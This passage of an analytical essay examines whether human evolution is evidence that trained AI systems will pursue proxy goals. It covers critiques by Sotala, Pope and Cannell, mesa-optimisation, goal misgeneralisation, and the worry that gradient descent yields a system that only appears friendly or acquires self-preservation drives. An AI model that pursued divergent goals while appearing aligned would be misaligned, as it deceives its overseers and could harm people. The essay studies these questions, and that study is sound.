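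2. Humans don't pursue fitness. They use contraception, for example, and choose sweet drinks that contain no energy.
3. This is because selection gave humans proxies for fitness, such as a liking for sex and sweetness, which came apart from fitness in a new environment.
4. So trained systems will probably also pursue proxies that come apart from their training objectives.

Hubinger and colleagues used humans as an example in their 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation. Natural selection was the outer process, and it produced the human brain, an optimiser with aims of its own. In his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, claimed more generally that training a system on an exact and simple objective doesn't make it pursue that objective. In the same year, Nate Soares wrote that when people became able to reason about spreading their genes, they didn't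 start eating and having sex for that purpose. "Instead," he wrote, "they invent condoms." They restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a liking for sweet and fatty things led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos, and a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them became a big one.

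Dan Hendrycks makes a separate argument, discussed in Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and so acquire drives such as self-preservation. His argument could succeed even if human evolution were a poor guide to training.

### Whether people pursue fitness

Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that is better at working out where to find food and safety. The swap would not make you less attractive to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but most people would surely refuse. Soares also doubts that parents would stop loving their children if the children could exchange their DNA for silicon.

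A comment on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) notes that men don't spend their life savings on the chance to donate sperm. This is better evidence than the thought experiments because people really have this choice. Cannell replies that plenty of people have explicitly wanted descendants, including nobles who cared about their bloodlines. That is true, but men's lack of interest in sperm donation suggests that most want children to raise, not just copies of their genes.

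Contraception is a more doubtful example. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, points out that people could limit their families long before modern contraceptives, by killing or neglecting newborns. Anthropologists found that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. Foragers also tend to have fewer children than farmers, whose children can help with the work. A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents also had to want to look after them. In Sotala's view, people have always weighed having children against other things they want.

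This is good evidence that modern contraception didn't suddenly break a simple link between sex and children. But it doesn't show that people pursue fitness, or that they once did. A forager who can carry only one small child may raise more children to adulthood by abandoning a newborn in a bad year, so infanticide might sometimes have increased fitness. A rich couple who stop at one child could probably raise several more. To test whether people behave as if maximising fitness, researchers would have to compare actual family sizes with the sizes that would leave the most descendants in each society.

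Sweeteners are weaker evidence than they seem. If someone who chooses a diet drink has plenty to eat, the missing energy doesn't reduce the number of descendants she has. The third premise also holds only if the liking for sweetness spread in the past because it went together with reproductive success. Sweetness would be a proxy whether this was because of fruit or milk. But people's enjoyment of art may be a by-product that never helped anyone reproduce, in which case it isn't an example of a proxy that stopped working.

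### Whether natural selection has an objective

Sotala also rejects the first premise, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't what selection is for. In one example, a breeder wants lighter moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 have one copy and 16 have none, so there are 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies of the gene, the fitnesses of the two variants are:

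light: (36 × 100 + 36 × 50) / 120 = 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: (36 × 50 + 8 × 100) / 80 = 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder was selecting for lightness, and these numbers measure how strongly. It would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness. The calculation is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see. In England, selection favoured light moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, then light ones again when the air became cleaner. The paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* similarly argues that fitness, on each of its four main definitions, measures the intensity of selection.

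In a comment on Sotala's essay, a defender of the analogy replied that cause and effect differ between breeding and natural selection. A breeder can choose a colour at random, and the fitness of each colour depends on that choice. In the wild, dark moths became common because they survived and reproduced better, so survival and reproduction are better candidates for the objective than any particular colour. The commenter compared this with AlphaGo, a program trained to play the board game Go. A tactic might win games early in training and lose them later, once opponents learn to defend against it, but the program is still being trained to win.

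As with the frog that catches flies and food, both descriptions fit the same history. But here the choice of description affects the second premise. Most people still pursue what selection favoured if our ancestors were selected for caring about their children, but not if they were selected for fitness.

Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because a powerful AI system might decide that its designers' wishes were just as incoherent, and not care about them anyway. That might happen, but it is a further prediction about AI and doesn't help establish what natural selection was optimising.

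Sotala draws the opposite lesson from human evolution. Selection favoured different traits at different times, while developers can keep rewarding the same thing, so a trained system should be more likely to continue doing what it was selected for. However, the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was also constant.

### Human numbers

Cannell accepts the comparison between evolution and training but thinks humans are an example of success. If we measure success by the number of copies of a species' genes, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape.

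Critics replied that selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether the population grows or shrinks. For example, a gene that gives its carriers slightly more young than their neighbours, but makes everyone less fertile as it becomes more common, will spread through the whole population even if the population shrinks as a result. Cannell answers that selection between groups works against such genes, and that humans are successful by any reasonable measure.

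Evolutionary success, however we measure it, doesn't tell us what people pursue. The human population has grown largely because farming and medicine kept people alive, which they wanted for its own sake. Population growth does show that people's goals haven't yet stopped them from reproducing, which counts against the idea that a system with the wrong goal will immediately do badly on its original objective.

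Cannell also argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of extinct civilisations built by other animals. We don't, but this is weak evidence because, as a commenter pointed out, intelligent species may be rare. There would then be no ruins even if such species usually died out.

### Designing a learner and training one

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system suddenly becomes capable in many new areas while the methods that kept it well-behaved stop working. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to comparing natural selection with training. Pope says that evolution shaped people's brains and reward signals, and that each person then learns what to pursue during her life. On this account, natural selection is more like choosing a program's design and reward code than like training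 it.

On this view, a Stone Age hunter and a modern office worker are the results of two training runs in different environments. Suppose an engineer trains one program in levels with yellow keys and a fresh copy in levels with blue keys. If the two programs end up with different goals, neither has misgeneralised, because each learned from its own levels. To see misgeneralisation, she would have to move a trained program to new levels. The simulations by Singh and colleagues also suggest that a difference between fitness and reward needn't be a failure, since a limited learner can achieve higher fitness when it is rewarded for something else.

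The strength of this objection depends on how much of human motivation is learned. In an answer to the question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes largely agrees that evolution designs a learner. But he notes that the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning during life a smaller role, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the psychologists' view. The objection is probably stronger for learned desires than for innate ones. Babies seem to be born liking sugar, so modern and Stone Age babies start with much the same desire for it. But people learn at least partly from those around them how many children to want, so a modern couple who want two may never have had their ancestors' goals.

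People who grow up as foragers and move to a city as adults would be a closer match to a trained system in a new environment. Researchers could study which of the migrants' goals persisted and which changed. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people keep learning after they move, while a trained system may not.

Pope concludes that if we understand why something happened in human evolution, and that cause is absent from AI development, we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI at all. Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from similar past cases. His reply seems to defend the analogy too strongly. If we know that rust made a bridge fall, its fall isn't evidence that wooden bridges are dangerous. But one general cause does apply to AI, which is that we can't use past success to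 distinguish between goals that would have led to the same behaviour. We can establish this from CoinRun and from Friedl and colleagues' proof, without mentioning evolution.

Pope also doubts that AI systems will change as abruptly as humans did. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in one generation. Most animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die. If humans pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn through culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers have no comparable body of lost learning to start passing on. Pope allows that AI systems might speed up AI research, but says this would be a different process, whose risks people should study directly. If he is right, the human case is a poor guide to how suddenly a trained system will face new options.

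### Genes, dogs and gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training differs from natural selection in important ways. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each adjustable number would affect the score, then changes all the numbers slightly to improve it. The book's online supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* contrasts this with natural selection acting on the human genome, which holds only about 750 megabytes. Genes that made people genuinely friendly were a compact way to make them look friendly to others. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it could produce a system that acts friendly without being friendly.

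*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, also starts from the differences but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Developers choose a system's training data and rewards, much as breeders choose which animals mate and how they live. People bred dogs to live with humans, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Training should work better still, because gradient descent adjusts a system directly instead of waiting for useful mutations. Language models can also represent what their developers want, whereas the human genome contains no concept of fitness. The essay acknowledges that a model can understand what its developers want without wanting it too, and that an extremely intelligent dog might prefer to replace humans with better owners.

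Dog breeding shows that selection can produce something close to what the breeders wanted. But breeders have tested dogs only where people control the dogs' food and movement, so we can't infer from this what an animal bred to be friendly would do if it had more power than its breeders.

Both predictions depend mainly on how gradient descent works, which researchers can investigate without comparing it to evolution. If a model's friendliness consists of many separate patterns, for instance, training it to be unfriendly in one area should leave the others mostly intact. The emergent misalignment of GPT-4o is some evidence against separate patterns, though it also suggests that a little training can undo a model's good behaviour. The supplement itself advises using biological analogies with care.

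### What the analogy predicts

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of the book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" (listed among the critiques in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*). Whether or not the book as a whole is unfalsifiable, the argument from evolution can make testable predictions, but it is hard to find predictions that rival arguments don't also make.

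A simple rival to the explanation drawn from human evolution is that systems learn wrong goals only where training fails to separate them from the right one. Both explanations predict that an agent may ignore the coin if the coin is always at the end of the level during training. If the human case is a good guide, more varied training should often leave systems pursuing proxies even after it has exposed many of the differences between the proxies and the right goal, whereas the rival explanation predicts that the proxies will mostly disappear. The experiments so far are mixed. A little variety was enough to mostly remove the proxy in CoinRun, but not in the maze with the cheese.

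Another test concerns when a system learns what its objective is. People discovered the concept of fitness long after their likings had evolved, whereas a language model can learn what its developers want before they begin to reward it. Researchers could explain the purpose of a reward to one copy of a model before training and to another copy afterwards, using training in which a proxy earns the same reward. They could then give both copies a choice between the proxy and the intended goal. If the early explanation made no difference, there would be less reason to expect trained models to do better than humans in this respect. (Our ancestors did understand what grandchildren were, though, and selection still didn't make everyone care about them above all else.)

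Even if everyone agreed that humans had diverged from their objective, they would be only one case. The probability of seeing divergence in one case chosen at random equals the rate at which processes like training and natural selection produce intelligent systems with divergent goals. The human case would therefore favour a rate of 90% over one of 10% by a factor of 9, but over one of 50% by a factor of only 1.8. Even these factors assume a random choice, and humans weren't chosen at random from a set that includes AI systems.

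Adding other animals wouldn't help much. Wolves don't pursue fitness as such either, but they can't understand the concept, and natural selection working through genes produced them too. Even a million species produced that way would be weak evidence about a different process. Yudkowsky and Soares also say in their supplement that if evolution ran again from around the jellyfish stage, it would almost certainly not produce the same values. If so, even natural selection could have had many other results, and we have seen only one at our level of intelligence.

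### Possible, likely and large

In the discussion of his essay, Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, that a system trained to pursue something in one environment may not continue to pursue it in another. He rejects the strong version, that human history gives us good reason to expect an extreme change. One of his reasons is that people still have most of the desires they were selected to have.

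The defender of the analogy thinks the weak version is enough to cause serious concern, because an old desire can lead to very new behaviour. In a later comment on the essay, they note that people had long feared death and cared about others, but these motives led them to eradicate smallpox only recently. Sotala replies that ancient people would have understood why anyone wanted to do this. That is probably true, and it suggests that people's values haven't changed beyond recognition. But a system could still do great harm for reasons its designers understood.

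A commenter on Cannell's essay says almost everyone agrees that a system trained on some objective may or may not end up wanting it. In the commenter's view, people disagree about how often a system would fail catastrophically if its developers took no special precautions. The commenter puts the rate at perhaps 50% for the kind of system they expect people to build, but doesn't base this on evolution, because different learning methods may have very different failure rates.

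The same divergent goal can also do more or less harm depending on the system's options. Suppose an animal pursues sweetness but needs energy, and each food has a made-up score out of 10 for both. Berries score 4 for sweetness and 4 for energy, and figs score 7 for each. The animal chooses figs, as it would if it were pursuing energy. If it is then offered a diet drink that scores 9 for sweetness and 0 for energy, it chooses the drink and gets 7 fewer points of energy than it would from figs. If it is offered honey instead, which scores 9 for each, it chooses the honey and gets 2 more points of energy than it would from figs.

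Soares expects powerful AI systems to encounter many more cases like the diet drink, because the best option for one goal is often extreme and may be very bad for another. This is a plausible reason to think divergence could become large as systems gain more options. But whether it does depends on which options they will have and how closely their goals match the intended ones, and human evolution doesn't show either.
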